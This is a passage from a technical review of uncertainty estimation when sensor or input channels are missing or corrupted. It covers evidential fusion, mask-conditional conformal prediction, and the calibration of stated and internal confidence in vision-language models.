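Other repairs change the inputs to the fusion. *Evidential Deep Partial Multi-View Classification With Discount Fusion* (2024) fills in any missing data, then learns factors that reduce each channel's evidence. *Robust Fuzzy Multi-view Learning under View Conflict* (2026) gives less weight to channels that are uncertain or disagree with the others. Weighting by disagreement only works with three or more channels.

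*Reliable Conflictive Multi-View Learning* (2024) argues that uncertainty should depend on the quality of the channels and should not fall just because there are more of them. *A Conflict-aware Evidential Framework for Reliable Sleep Stage Classification* (2026) makes a similar objection to existing evidential methods. Under the 2024 paper's fusion rule, adding a highly uncertain channel makes the result more uncertain. An absent channel with a vacuity of 1 would then no longer leave the result unchanged, so the system would have to use its presence mask to exclude that channel from fusion.

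### Whether the network learns how much it does not know

All these rules assume that a channel's vacuity is meaningful. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that evidential methods that work well in practice do so despite measuring uncertainty poorly. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) addresses the same question and notes that many researchers consider these methods state of the art for tasks such as recognizing unfamiliar inputs.

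A label records which answer was right, but not how much evidence the network should have had. Suppose that for some radar pattern, the object is a van 70% of the time. If the network gives "van" a probability of 70%, raising its total strength from 20 to 200 units lowers the main part of the training loss from an average of 0.637 to 0.613. Training therefore rewards the network for cutting its vacuity from 0.1 to 0.01, whether it has seen that pattern ten times or ten million times. Only the penalty on wrong-class evidence pushes the other way, so the final vacuity depends partly on the weight the designers gave that penalty. Epistemic uncertainty should depend on how much the network has had the chance to learn.

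Shen and colleagues suggest adding uncertainty about the network itself, which makes evidential methods more faithful but requires more computation. Viktor Bengs and colleagues made an earlier form of the criticism in 2022, when they argued that networks with different epistemic uncertainties can have identical training losses. Moayedikia responds that the approach is still valid, but that designers need to regularize carefully and check the results on data. That is a reasonable defence of using vacuity as a warning signal, since a signal can be useful without measuring exactly what it is named for, but a weaker defence of reporting "10% ignorance" to a driver as if the figure had a definite meaning.

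### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction doesn't need the network's confidence to be right. It measures the network's errors on a separate set of cases and uses them to decide how many answers to report. The standard version, split conformal prediction, works as follows for a target coverage of 1 − α:

1. Train the predictor on one part of the data and set aside n other cases for calibration.
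2. Give each calibration case a score that is higher when the prediction fits the truth less well, such as the absolute error of a distance estimate.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new input, report every answer whose score would be at or below the threshold.

With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 0.8 m and the car estimates a distance of 60 m, it reports 59.2 to 60.8 m.

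The method assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that all orderings of them are equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank among all 100 scores, so it is one of the 90 smallest at least 90% of the time. The intervals therefore reach the target coverage with any predictor, although a poor predictor's large errors make them wide.

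A finite interval at 90% coverage requires at least nine calibration cases. With nine, the threshold is the largest error. With eight, step 3 requires the ninth smallest error, which doesn't exist, so the method has to report every possible answer. Azizi (2026), in *Conformal Calibration for Multi-Modal Regression with Missing Modalities*, gives the corresponding minimum for 95% coverage as 19.

Nine calibration cases are enough to guarantee 90% coverage, but only on average over possible calibration sets. With any particular set of nine, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about nine percentage points. With 100 cases the difference is typically about three points, and Moayedikia recommends about 100 for a stable threshold.

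### Why one threshold fails when a channel is missing

Suppose a car has both camera and lidar for 90% of its inputs and only the camera for the other 10%. As before, the distance error is 0.49 m with both sensors and 2 m with the camera alone. A single threshold of 1.0 m gives 90% coverage overall, but coverage is much higher with both sensors than with the camera alone.

| Channels present | Coverage with one threshold of ±1.0 m | Threshold needed for 90% |
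|---|---|---|
| Camera and lidar | 96% | ±0.8 m |
| Camera only | 38% | ±3.3 m |

The single interval is too wide when the lidar works and much too narrow when it does not. These errors cancel, as they did for the system that always reported 90% confidence.

Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2023) proved in *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* that filling in missing inputs and then applying conformal prediction still gives the right average coverage. This holds whatever caused the inputs to be missing and for almost any way of filling them in, because the method treats calibration and test cases alike. But in a simulated problem with three inputs, coverage fell far below the target when the most informative input was missing, and fell further when others were missing too. In a problem with ten inputs, the predictor's intervals hardly widened as more inputs went missing, even though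 it was given a mask showing which inputs were present as an extra input.

They call the stronger requirement mask-conditional validity. Coverage must reach the target separately for every presence mask m:

P(truth is in the reported set | mask = m) ≥ 1 − α

### Calibrating each mask separately

The most direct solution is to calculate a separate threshold for each mask, using only calibration cases with that mask. Statisticians call this Mondrian conformal prediction. Each of the 2ᴹ − 1 masks for M channels needs its own calibration cases, so the number of cases required grows quickly with M.

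| Channels | Masks | Cases at nine per mask | Cases at 100 per mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 27 | 300 |
| 3 | 7 | 63 | 700 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,295 | 25,500 |

These totals assume that every mask is equally easy to find. If one combination of failures occurs once in 10,000 inputs, collecting nine examples takes about 90,000 inputs.

Zaffran and colleagues avoid waiting for rare failures by deleting channels from the calibration cases. If a new case has no lidar, their "exact" method takes the calibration cases that have every channel the new case has, deletes any additional channels, and computes the threshold from the resulting errors. With many channels, few calibration cases may qualify. Their "nested" method therefore keeps every calibration case, including those missing channels that the new case has. It temporarily deletes those channels from the new case before comparing the two. The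 nested method's intervals are often wider than necessary.

They tested both on predicting the platelet levels of 28,855 trauma patients from seven measurements, of which 7% were missing on average. For each mask with more than 200 patients, deletion brought coverage closer to the 90% target than ordinary conformal prediction did, and gave shorter intervals on average.

The proofs require that inputs be missing completely at random and that the absence of an input not itself help predict the answer. A car can easily violate the first condition if its camera tends to fail in storms, when the radar is also less accurate. Radar errors measured by deleting the camera data from clear-day recordings would then be too small, and the calculated intervals would be too narrow in storms.

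Zaffran, Josse and colleagues (2024) proved in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Missing Covariates* that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. A method that guarantees coverage for every mask without any assumption about the data must usually give an uninformative answer for rare masks, such as every possible distance. In their simulations, the deletion approach kept its coverage in many cases where missingness depended on the inputs. It failed when missingness was directly informative about the answer, unless the method could fill in the missing inputs accurately.

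*Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data* (2025) likewise needs inputs to be missing completely at random for its proof, although its method also worked in simulations without that condition. *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (Fan, Park and colleagues, 2025) allows any cause of missingness. It fills in missing inputs in the calibration cases with randomly drawn plausible values, deletes the inputs that the new case lacks, and gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble real cases with the same inputs missing. Its intervals were much narrower than those of the earlier methods. However, the weights depend on an estimated ratio of two probability distributions, and a poor estimate reduces coverage.

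*Beyond Imputation* (Fan, Vo and colleagues, November 2026) avoids filling in missing inputs by using decision trees, which can handle missing values directly. It lets the threshold vary with the trees' output and the mask. One version guarantees coverage whenever a particular input is missing, averaged over which other inputs are missing. Another guarantees coverage for each mask that occurs in the calibration data. For other masks, the guarantee is only approximate and depends on how well the method generalizes to them.

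### What restored coverage costs

Azizi measured how much wider the intervals have to be when a whole channel is missing, using four datasets that combine tabular data with text, images or both. Azizi deleted the same channel from every calibration and test case and set the target coverage at 95%. The table gives results for apartment rents in Switzerland and for IMDB-WIKI, a collection of photographs of people.

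| Dataset | Missing channels | Coverage with the complete-data threshold | Coverage with a matching threshold | Change in interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rents | Text | 90.7% | 94.2% | +21% |
| Rents | Images | 86.6% | 94.2% | +41% |
| Rents | Text and images | 79.0% | 94.6% | +71% |
| IMDB-WIKI | Text | 95.0% | 95.0% | +1% |
| IMDB-WIKI | Images | 75.9% | 95.3% | +123% |

On IMDB-WIKI, losing the text barely changed the width of the intervals, while losing the images more than doubled it. The width therefore depends on what the missing channel contributed, and the number of missing channels is a poor guide to it. Azizi also tried a single threshold for all incomplete inputs. On IMDB-WIKI, it gave 99.8% coverage without text, with intervals twice as wide as necessary, but only 93.4% coverage without images.

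Conformal prediction can also respond to conflict between channels, which Dempster's rule handles badly. Azizi trained a separate predictor for each channel and measured the spread of their predictions. In the third of cases with the most disagreement, coverage with a single threshold averaged 92.3%. Widening the intervals as disagreement increased raised this to 93.7%, and using a separate threshold for that third raised it to 94.8%. Disagreement is zero when only one channel is left, so Azizi based the tests with missing channels on the mask instead.

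### Modality-Conditioned Conformal Fusion

Moayedikia's method, Modality-Conditioned Conformal Fusion (MCCF), appeared in August 2026 and joins the evidential and conformal approaches. Each channel has its own encoder, and the encoders exchange information only through a few shared vectors. Training uses modality dropout. Each channel then produces its own evidence, another output produces evidence from the fused features, and Dempster's rule combines them all. An absent channel contributes a vacuity of 1. Finally, the method gives each possible answer a score and compares it with a threshold for the current mask:

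score = 1 − p + λu

Here p is the answer's fused probability, u is the fused vacuity, and λ is a constant chosen on validation data.

The tests used the handwritten and spoken digits, the video clips labelled for sentiment, clips from talks labelled as humorous or not, and an artificial problem with four channels. The target coverage was 90%. The results for sentiment, which has seven possible answers, were as follows.

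| Channels present | Coverage | Vacuity | Accuracy of the top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, sound, video | 88.6% | 0.17 | 45.3% |
| Text, sound | 89.6% | 0.20 | 43.6% |
| Text, video | 88.6% | 0.21 | 45.5% |
| Sound, video | 90.2% | 0.28 | 40.7% |
| Text | 90.2% | 0.24 | 45.3% |
| Sound | 88.1% | 0.31 | 39.2% |
| Video | 90.7% | 0.33 | 41.7% |

Coverage ranged from 88.9% to 89.3% across the three masks of the digit data, and from 87.7% to 92.2% across the seven masks of the humour data, with only about 150 test cases per humour mask. Across the 15 masks of the artificial problem, it ranged from 85.6% to 94.7%. With complete inputs from the real datasets, the method was about as accurate as similar networks without conformal calibration.

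The sets are large, containing on average 5.65 of the ten digits, 4.72 of the seven sentiment levels, and 1.72 of the two humour answers. If none of the humour sets was empty, 72% contained both answers and so gave no information about whether the clip was funny. Moayedikia states that the sets widen when channels are missing but reports their sizes only as averages over all masks, so the results don't show how much they widen.

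The score formula even works against that aim within a single mask. Vacuity raises the score of every answer, and only answers with scores at or below the threshold enter the set, so more ignorance makes it harder for an answer to enter. With λ at 0.5 and a threshold of 1, for example, an answer needs a probability of at least 5% when the vacuity is 0.1, but at least 25% when it is 0.5. Coverage for the mask as a whole is still correct because the threshold comes from scores calculated in the same way.

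Vacuity was more useful for showing which channel mattered. In the humour data, it was between 0.07 and 0.09 whenever text was present and about 0.19 whenever it was absent. However, low vacuity did not mean the answer was reliable. With all three channels present, vacuity was 0.07, but the method was right only 61% of the time on a two-way choice.

MCCF's coverage guarantee comes entirely from thresholds that the method calculates after training. Moayedikia acknowledges this, but also describes MCCF as the first method to guarantee coverage under arbitrary patterns of availability through its architecture rather than later recalibration. In all the tests on real data, Moayedikia switched off an optional part of the training that would have encouraged smaller sets. Zaffran and colleagues had already guaranteed coverage for each mask in 2023, and their 2024 paper covers classification as well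 as numerical predictions. Fan, Park and colleagues had already removed the restriction on why inputs are missing. MCCF is new in combining such guarantees with evidential outputs for each channel.

"Arbitrary patterns" also needs qualifying, because each mask must have enough calibration cases. The artificial problem had 1,500 cases for 15 masks, or about 100 each. With eight cameras, the digit data's 5,000 calibration cases would average about 20 per mask. Moayedikia proposes grouping similar masks when cases are scarce, but then the guarantee applies only to each group as a whole.

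The comparison with a single threshold probably exaggerates the benefit on the digit data. That threshold gave 74% coverage overall. A single threshold calibrated on cases with the same mix of masks should have given about 90%, though its coverage would still have varied across masks. The threshold used covered 89% of complete inputs, so its calibration cases were probably mostly complete.

### A channel that is present but corrupted

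Calibration by mask requires that the system know which channels are missing and that calibration cases be exchangeable with new cases that have the same mask. Fog on the lidar meets the first condition but not the second. The mask still records both sensors as present, so the car uses the clear-weather threshold of ±0.8 m. The actual error in the earlier fog example is 3.8 m, so that interval contains the true distance only about 17% of the time.

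Moayedikia takes a general bound for such cases from work by Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues. Coverage for a mask is at least 1 − α − Δ, where Δ measures the difference between the calibration and test distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. If fog makes the inputs entirely unlike the calibration cases, Δ is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. Marzullo's intervals, by contrast, remain valid whatever the false readings are, as long as few enough sensors are wrong.

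The evidential half of MCCF does not solve this problem. An absent channel has a vacuity of 1 because the software sets its features to zero. But a white camera image still passes through the encoder and may produce strong evidence for the wrong answer. Dempster's rule would then add that evidence to the total and lower the reported ignorance.

Including foggy drives in the calibration data would restore coverage only on average across clear and foggy weather. A separate threshold for fog would restore coverage in fog with enough foggy calibration cases, but the car would first have to detect that fog was degrading its lidar.

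## Asking a vision-language model how sure it is

The methods described so far need a sensor's error model, a limit on the number of faults, access to a network's outputs, or a set of calibration cases. Someone who photographs a road sign and asks a vision-language model about it usually has none of these, but can still ask the model how sure it is. Researchers call the number in the reply verbalized confidence, as opposed to internal confidence, which they compute from the model's output probabilities.

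### The case for a stated number

Companies that sell access to a model often withhold its output probabilities, so users see only the text. Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do not Know*, give this as their reason for studying stated confidence. A statement such as "I'm 80% sure" is also very easy to request, and people who could not interpret a covariance matrix can understand it.

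Borszukovszki and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Katherine Tian and colleagues, which found that models' stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling. The study tested text models trained with human feedback, in which people's judgments of answers guide the training. One possible reason for the result is that this training makes the probabilities less reliable. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that it consistently makes calibration worse.

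Those models received their questions as intact text. When a vision-language model receives a degraded photograph, its stated confidence also has to fall if the picture no longer supports the answer.

### Obtaining the two kinds of confidence

Researchers get a stated confidence by adding an instruction to the question. Borszukovszki and colleagues asked for a rating between 0 and 100%, placed in brackets after the answer. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) includes a stricter prompt that requires a whole number for every answer option in a machine-readable format. A program then searches the reply for the number and divides it by 100.

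Some models don't state their confidence when asked. Ferdous tried three prompts on five photographs with SmolVLM, a small open model, and got a usable number in one of 15 attempts. Qwen2-VL-2B, another small model, gave both an answer and a confidence only when the prompt included a worked example. The example showed a confidence of 85, and the model reported about 90 nearly every time. Ferdous acknowledges that the prompt may be partly responsible.

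Internal confidence is calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, as it writes. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.98, their average is 0.91 and their product, the probability of the whole answer, is 0.74. Ferdous used the average and left out the tokens of the stated confidence, because including them would have mixed stated and internal confidence.

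A third approach is to ask the model the same question several times with some randomness in the output. If the answers differ, the model is uncertain.

### Corrupted photographs

Borszukovszki and colleagues tested GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, three proprietary models from 2023 and 2024. They corrupted photographs with random noise, blur or JPEG compression at five strengths, and checked more than 3,700 answers by hand. The test set had 36 everyday questions, 29 deliberately tricky ones and 13 counting tasks.

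As the corruption got stronger, accuracy fell but confidence hardly changed, so ECE rose. The rise was clear for all three corruptions on the tricky questions, but small for blur and compression on the everyday ones. In one case, GPT-4 Vision correctly identified a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence. After the researchers added noise, it answered that there was nothing unusual on the sheep, again with 95% confidence.

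The models sometimes refused to answer, and the researchers excluded those cases when calculating accuracy and confidence. GPT-4 Vision refused much more often than the others on blurred images and had the lowest ECE. Refusals can improve calibration even if the model's stated confidence doesn't change. Suppose a model answers 100 questions at 90% confidence and gets 60 right, a gap of 30 points. If it refuses 30 of the questions it would have got wrong, it gets 60 out of 70 right and the gap falls to about 4 points. Refusing helps in this way only if the model notices the damage. The three models recognized heavy blur more often than noise, which they occasionally mistook for a pointillist painting.

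In the counting tasks, the models had to give a 95% confidence interval for each count. In most cases, fewer than a quarter of the intervals contained the true number. The models' best guesses were often close, but the intervals were far too narrow. The models refused only 11 of 624 counting requests, although one photograph showed bamboo that nobody could have counted.

With so few images, the exact percentages are uncertain. The models' internal probabilities were unavailable, so the experiment could not show whether those probabilities would have given a better warning.

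### Stated and internal confidence on the same answers

Ferdous made that comparison in July 2026 with Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, open models with about two billion parameters each. The test used 100 photographs of food, each with four possible answers. Ferdous simulated six kinds of damage at three strengths each. Including the clean images, this made 19 conditions and a total of 3,800 predictions from the two models. The table shows some of the results for Qwen2-VL-2B.

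| Condition | Accuracy | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99% | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Severe glare | 87% | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe motion blur | 93% | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Moderate low light | 92% | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe low light | 22% | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The average stated confidence was between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. Internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.99 in every condition except severe low light. That condition had the most errors. Accuracy fell 77 points from its clean level, while internal confidence fell about 6 points and stated confidence about 3. The AUROC of internal confidence dropped to 0.62, slightly below that of stated confidence, and its margin of error included 0.5, which is chance level.

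SmolVLM's internal confidence was less useful to begin with. Its AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.96. In severe glare the model was 74% accurate, with an average internal confidence of about 0.90. In severe low light its accuracy was 42%, its confidence 0.84 and its AUROC 0.54.

With 100 photographs per condition, even the AUROC for severe glare depends on only 13 wrong answers. The test also covered only one subject, and it could not measure refusals because it forced the models to choose an answer.

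### Why rescaling does not help

Temperature scaling made Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence worse calibrated in severe low light. For a single stated number, a temperature T raises the odds to the power 1/T, so Ferdous's temperature of 0.5 squares them. A confidence of 0.90, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes 81 to 1, or 0.988, which almost exactly matches the 99% accuracy on clean images. But in severe low light, the same temperature also raises the average stated confidence, from 0.87 to about 0.98.

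Using a higher temperature for dark images would not solve the problem either. A confidence above 50% stays above 50% at any temperature. Rescaling also keeps the confidences in the same order, so AUROC cannot change. If the model reports 90% for both a right and a wrong answer, the two confidences will still be equal after rescaling.

### A larger model

A second experiment, in *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026), tested whether the gap between the two signals disappears in a larger model. It compared Qwen2-VL-2B with the seven-billion-parameter version, again on 100 food photographs in 19 conditions. Two of the three models were quantized, meaning their weights were stored with 4 bits each instead of 16 to save memory.

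| Model | Average accuracy | AUROC, stated | AUROC, internal | Replies with a usable number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, 16-bit | 90.4% | 0.56 | 0.95 | 99% |
| 2B, 4-bit | 88.8% | 0.61 | 0.80 | 64% |
| 7B, 4-bit | 93.5% | 0.69 | 0.98 | 100% |

At the same 4-bit precision, the larger model's internal confidence was much better than the smaller model's, but its stated confidence was only slightly better. Quantization hardly affected the small model's accuracy but made its internal confidence much less useful, so an accuracy check alone would miss the loss.

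ECE again did not show which signal was more useful. For the 16-bit model, stated confidence was less useful but looked better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.011 compared with 0.053 for internal confidence.

Ferdous then set a threshold on internal confidence so that each model would answer 90% of clean images, and applied the same threshold to damaged images. In severe glare, the 7B model answered 44% of the questions, all correctly. The 4-bit 2B model answered 65%, and 18% of those answers were wrong. In severe low light, the 7B model answered 39%, again without an error, though 39 correct answers are still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%. Ferdous recommends checking image quality separately before giving the model a very dark picture.

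The 16-bit Qwen2-VL-2B was 22% accurate in severe low light in the first experiment and 60% accurate in the second, although the degradation settings were the same. Ferdous does not explain the difference, which is too large to be chance. Accuracy fell sharply in both experiments, but the most dramatic result in the first needs to be replicated.

### When token probabilities do not follow the image

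Internal confidence looks less reliable in other experiments. In *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) added increasing amounts of noise to the part of an image needed to answer the question. Accuracy fell sharply, but confidence, computed from token probabilities over the entire response, barely changed.

The length of the text probably explains part of the difference from Ferdous's results. Suppose a 50-token response contains one object name and 49 tokens of routine wording, each with a probability of 0.98. If noise lowers the probability of the object name from 0.95 to 0.40, the average over the response falls only from 0.979 to 0.968. Ferdous averaged over the answer alone, usually a few tokens, so the same drop would lower the average more.

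*Look Before You Commit* (2026) reports that nearly 90% of the high-confidence word choices in diffusion language models were insensitive to the image. These models fill in the words of a reply over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Before the model fixed each word, the researchers computed the word's probability with and without the image. The choices that did depend on the image were mostly near the start, and later ones followed from what usually comes next in such text. A model can therefore be confident in its wording with little evidence from the image, which is also how it can describe an image that nobody supplied.

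A model's internal probabilities do respond to damaged input when researchers examine the competing answers directly. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four small open models 2,765 questions, each with an image that supported one answer and a text that supported another. Blurring the image shifted the models' preference smoothly towards the text's answer, and replacing words in the text with random ones shifted it back towards the image's.

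A version of Bayes' rule described these shifts well:

s = β_T e_T + β_V e_V + π

Here s is the log odds of the text's answer. The terms e_T and e_V are the evidence from the text and the image, measured by showing the model each one alone, and π is the model's preference when it is shown neither. For a calibrated observer, both weights β would be 1. Suppose e_T is 2, e_V is −3 and π is 0. With weights of 1, s is −1 and the text's answer has a probability of 27%. If blur weakens e_V to −0.5, that probability rises to 82%.

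Barua and colleagues fitted the formula's weights only to cases with at most one damaged input, but the formula still explained 69% to 86% of the variation in s when both inputs were damaged. With both weights fixed at 1, it explained 48% to 72%. The models therefore add up evidence roughly as estimation theory prescribes, but they give one source too much or too little weight. The experiment does not show that the resulting probabilities are calibrated, because it measured a preference between two supplied answers, neither of which counted as correct.

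### Models that reason with images

The experiments above mostly used small or older models. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares stated confidence across a wider range of models, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which can work with the image itself while reasoning. It also covers OpenAI's o1, which reasons mainly in text, and GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-VL, which are general models trained to follow instructions.

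The table gives results from three collections of problems. MMMU-Pro covers many academic subjects, and MathVision has math problems with diagrams. IsoBench presents the same problem both as an image and as text, for example as the graph of a function and as its equation.

| Model | Accuracy, MMMU-Pro | ECE, MMMU-Pro | ECE, MathVision | ECE, IsoBench images | ECE, IsoBench text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
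| o3 | 73.7% | 0.047 | 0.111 | 0.037 | 0.081 |
| o4-mini | 68.7% | 0.174 | 0.327 | 0.110 | 0.058 |
| o1 | 70.4% | 0.245 | 0.447 | 0.265 | 0.109 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0% | 0.321 | 0.535 | 0.216 | 0.131 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 53.8% | 0.392 | 0.580 | 0.431 | 0.200 |

Most models were worse calibrated on images than on equivalent text. In the mathematics part of IsoBench, the ECE of Qwen2.5-VL 72B was 0.353 with images and 0.008 with text. The model usually stated high confidence, which matched its high accuracy on the text problems but exceeded its accuracy on the images.

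An overconfident model's ECE falls whenever its accuracy rises, so some of the differences in the table reflect ability. Ability doesn't explain o3's result on MMMU-Pro, where it was only about three points more accurate than o1 but its ECE was 20 points lower. The average gap between confidence and accuracy can't exceed ECE, so o3's average stated confidence was at most 78%. If o1 was overconfident throughout, its average was about 95%.

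It is unclear whether reasoning with images caused the improvement. Both models in that group came from one company that has not published how it trained them, and o4-mini did much worse than o3. The images were also undamaged, so the test doesn't show whether o3's confidence would fall in glare. Both models date from 2025, and none of the experiments described here covers the leading models of late 2026, for which the results may not hold.

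Xuan and colleagues also tried prompting the model to describe the picture and state its confidence in the description, then take that assessment into account when answering the question. On the IsoBench images, this reduced the ECE of Qwen2.5-VL 72B from 0.431 to 0.365 and raised its accuracy from 53.7% to 57.0%. The higher accuracy could account for about half of the fall in ECE.

### Training the stated number to follow the picture

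If models don't lower their stated confidence for poor images, developers can train them to do so. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, made training examples in four steps:

1. A small language model picks out the object that a question and its answer refer to, such as a steak on a plate.
2. Two vision programs find the object in the image and trace its outline.
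3. The method chooses a target confidence c between 0 and 100% and adds noise inside the outline, leaving the rest of the picture clear.
4. The example pairs the noisy picture with a request for a confidence rating, for which the correct reply is c.

The number of rounds of noise, rounded to a whole number, is

T = T_max × (1 − c/100)

If the maximum is 500 rounds, a target of 80% means 100 rounds and a target of 20% means 400. The first stage trains the model to reply with the target percentage, c. The second stage trains it to prefer the reply c to the reply 100 − c. For a target of 80%, it learns to prefer 80% to 20%. At a target of 50%, the two replies are identical, so the model learns nothing from the second stage.

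In the tests, the models had to say whether particular objects were in a picture, and the score was how often the answer with the highest stated confidence was right. On the hardest version of one benchmark, training raised this score from 4% to 72% for Qwen2-VL-7B and from 66% to 78% for InternVL2-8B. Expected calibration error (ECE) improved much less, falling from 0.477 to 0.395 for the first model and from 0.185 to 0.129 for the second.

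An ECE of nearly 0.4 is still poor. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. For the older Qwen-VL on questions about objects' attributes, training improved this score from 0.473 to 0.278, which is still worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always reporting 50%.

The method's weak point is that its formula maps noise to confidence without measuring accuracy. A target of 50% should mean the model is right half the time at that noise level. If the model can still recognize the steak 95% of the time, the training makes it underconfident. Zhao and colleagues also found that noise over the whole image did not improve calibration. Glare and fog usually affect much more than one object, so it is uncertain how well the method would transfer to them.

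Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, avoid fixed targets by comparing a clean image with a corrupted copy. The model answers the same question about both, and training applies the penalty

max(0, c_corrupted − c_clean + m + αs)

where the first two terms are the stated confidences, s is the strength of the corruption, and m and α are constants. If m + αs is 0.1 and the clean image gets 0.90, the penalty disappears once the confidence on the corrupted copy is 0.80 or lower. A separate penalty applies when a wrong answer to a question gets as much confidence as a right one. In tests with eight kinds of corruption, the clean-corrupted comparison substantially reduced ECE while leaving accuracy mostly unchanged. These corruptions covered whole images, so damage to the whole image can be useful in training after all.

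This penalty can also lower confidence too much. In Ferdous's first experiment, Qwen2-VL-2B was 99% accurate on moderately JPEG-compressed images, the same as on clean ones. A calibrated model should stay as confident on the compressed images, but the penalty would lower its confidence because they look worse.

### Does the model use its own reasoning?

*VL-Calibration* (2026) trains a model to state one confidence for what it sees and another for its reasoning. The method compares the model's output probabilities for the original image and an altered one to judge how much an answer depends on the picture. It combines the two stated numbers with a harmonic mean, so a visual confidence of 0.3 and a reasoning confidence of 0.9 give 0.45. A user who sees both stated numbers could tell that the doubt comes from the picture, which a single number would not show.

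Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, tested this training on Qwen3-VL-4B. Across ten benchmarks, the training cut average ECE from 0.432 to 0.116 and raised AUROC from 0.54 to 0.76. They then tested whether the model's stated confidence depended on what it had written beforehand.

The trained model's stated confidence depended very little on its written reasoning. When researchers hid the reasoning, the trained model's average confidence rose by about one point, while the untrained model's fell by about four. In another test, they replaced each model's description of the picture with a different one. The probabilities of the possible confidence ratings barely changed in 82% to 90% of the trained model's cases, compared with about 40% of the untrained model's. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck" in the reasoning did not systematically lower the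 confidence that followed.

Yang and colleagues suggest that a model could achieve a low ECE by learning how often it succeeds on questions of a given difficulty. With a degraded camera, such a model would still give high confidence to an easy question about a white image. However, the trained model's AUROC of 0.76 shows that its stated confidence does help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and the model may base that confidence directly on the image and the question. The tests changed the written reasoning but left the images intact, so they do not show whether confidence would fall if the image were damaged.

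### Comparing several answers

Sampling can reveal uncertainty without asking the model for a number. Lau, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *UMPIRE*, generate k answers to the same question and measure how much they differ in meaning and how improbable each one is. The model's internal features turn each answer into a vector of length 1, and answers with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The uncertainty is

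V = (1/2k) log det(ΦΦᵀ + εI) + (α/k) Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

The rows of Φ are the k vectors, pᵢ is the probability of answer i, α balances the two terms, and εI is a small correction that keeps the calculation stable. The determinant measures the volume that the vectors span. For two answers it is about 1 − r², where r is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. If the answers are "a van" and "a delivery van" and r is 0.99, the first term is about −0.98. If the answers are "a van" and "a steel plate" and r is 0.3, the first term rises to about −0.02, which means higher uncertainty. The second term adds uncertainty when the model assigns its own answers low probabilities.

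The method's average AUROC on five sets of questions about images was 0.80, compared with 0.79 for the best competing method. Its ECE was 0.070 after its scores were rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On one of these sets, the method reached an AUROC of 0.85 with two sampled answers and 0.87 with five, while the best method that used a single answer reached 0.63. The drawback is that the model has to answer several times, which matters most for long replies.

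The method can also be used with closed models. Lau and colleagues took answers from GPT-4o and computed the vectors and probabilities with a smaller open model, LLaVA-v1.5-13b. The resulting uncertainty estimates were better at detecting GPT-4o's errors than GPT-4o's stated confidence was. This weakens one argument for asking a model how sure it is, since a user who sees only the model's text can still estimate uncertainty from it. The open model is better for ranking answers than for assigning exact probabilities, because its probabilities may differ from those of the model that wrote the answers.

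To check that the score used the image, they kept the answers fixed and recomputed the score with a noisy image, a black image or no image. The score became worse at detecting errors, as it should if the image contributes useful information. But the answers came from intact images, so this test does not measure how much uncertainty rises when a model has to answer from a damaged one.

Sampling also cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time. If glare hides the van and the model answers "an empty road" with high probability in all five samples, both terms are low, so the estimated uncertainty is low too.

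## Must confidence fall when an input is removed?

A perfectly calibrated system that reports probabilities can often become more confident when it loses an input. *Calibrating Multimodal Learning* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trains networks under a rule that confidence should never rise when a channel drops out. The rule reflects the intuition that a system with less information, such as a car that has lost its radar, should be less confident, and it is sound for some kinds of uncertainty.

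### The rule and the penalty

Ma and colleagues define confidence as the highest probability the network gives to any answer. For a set of channels S and a smaller set T within it, the rule is

Conf(T) ≤ Conf(S)

The violating ranking rate measures how often a network breaks the rule. The test starts with all the channels and deletes them one at a time, in random order, until only one is left, comparing the confidence before and after each deletion. The rate is the share of these comparisons in which confidence went up. Its calculation doesn't use the correct answers.

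To reduce the rate, they add a penalty to the usual training loss:

max(0, Conf(T) − Conf(S))

If a network reports 69% confidence with camera and radar but 90% with radar alone, the penalty is 0.21. If confidence falls or stays the same, there is no penalty. Penalizing the plain difference instead, including negative values, made the network's confidence in single channels extremely low, because lowering it always reduced the loss. The penalty doesn't apply when the network's answer from all the channels is wrong.

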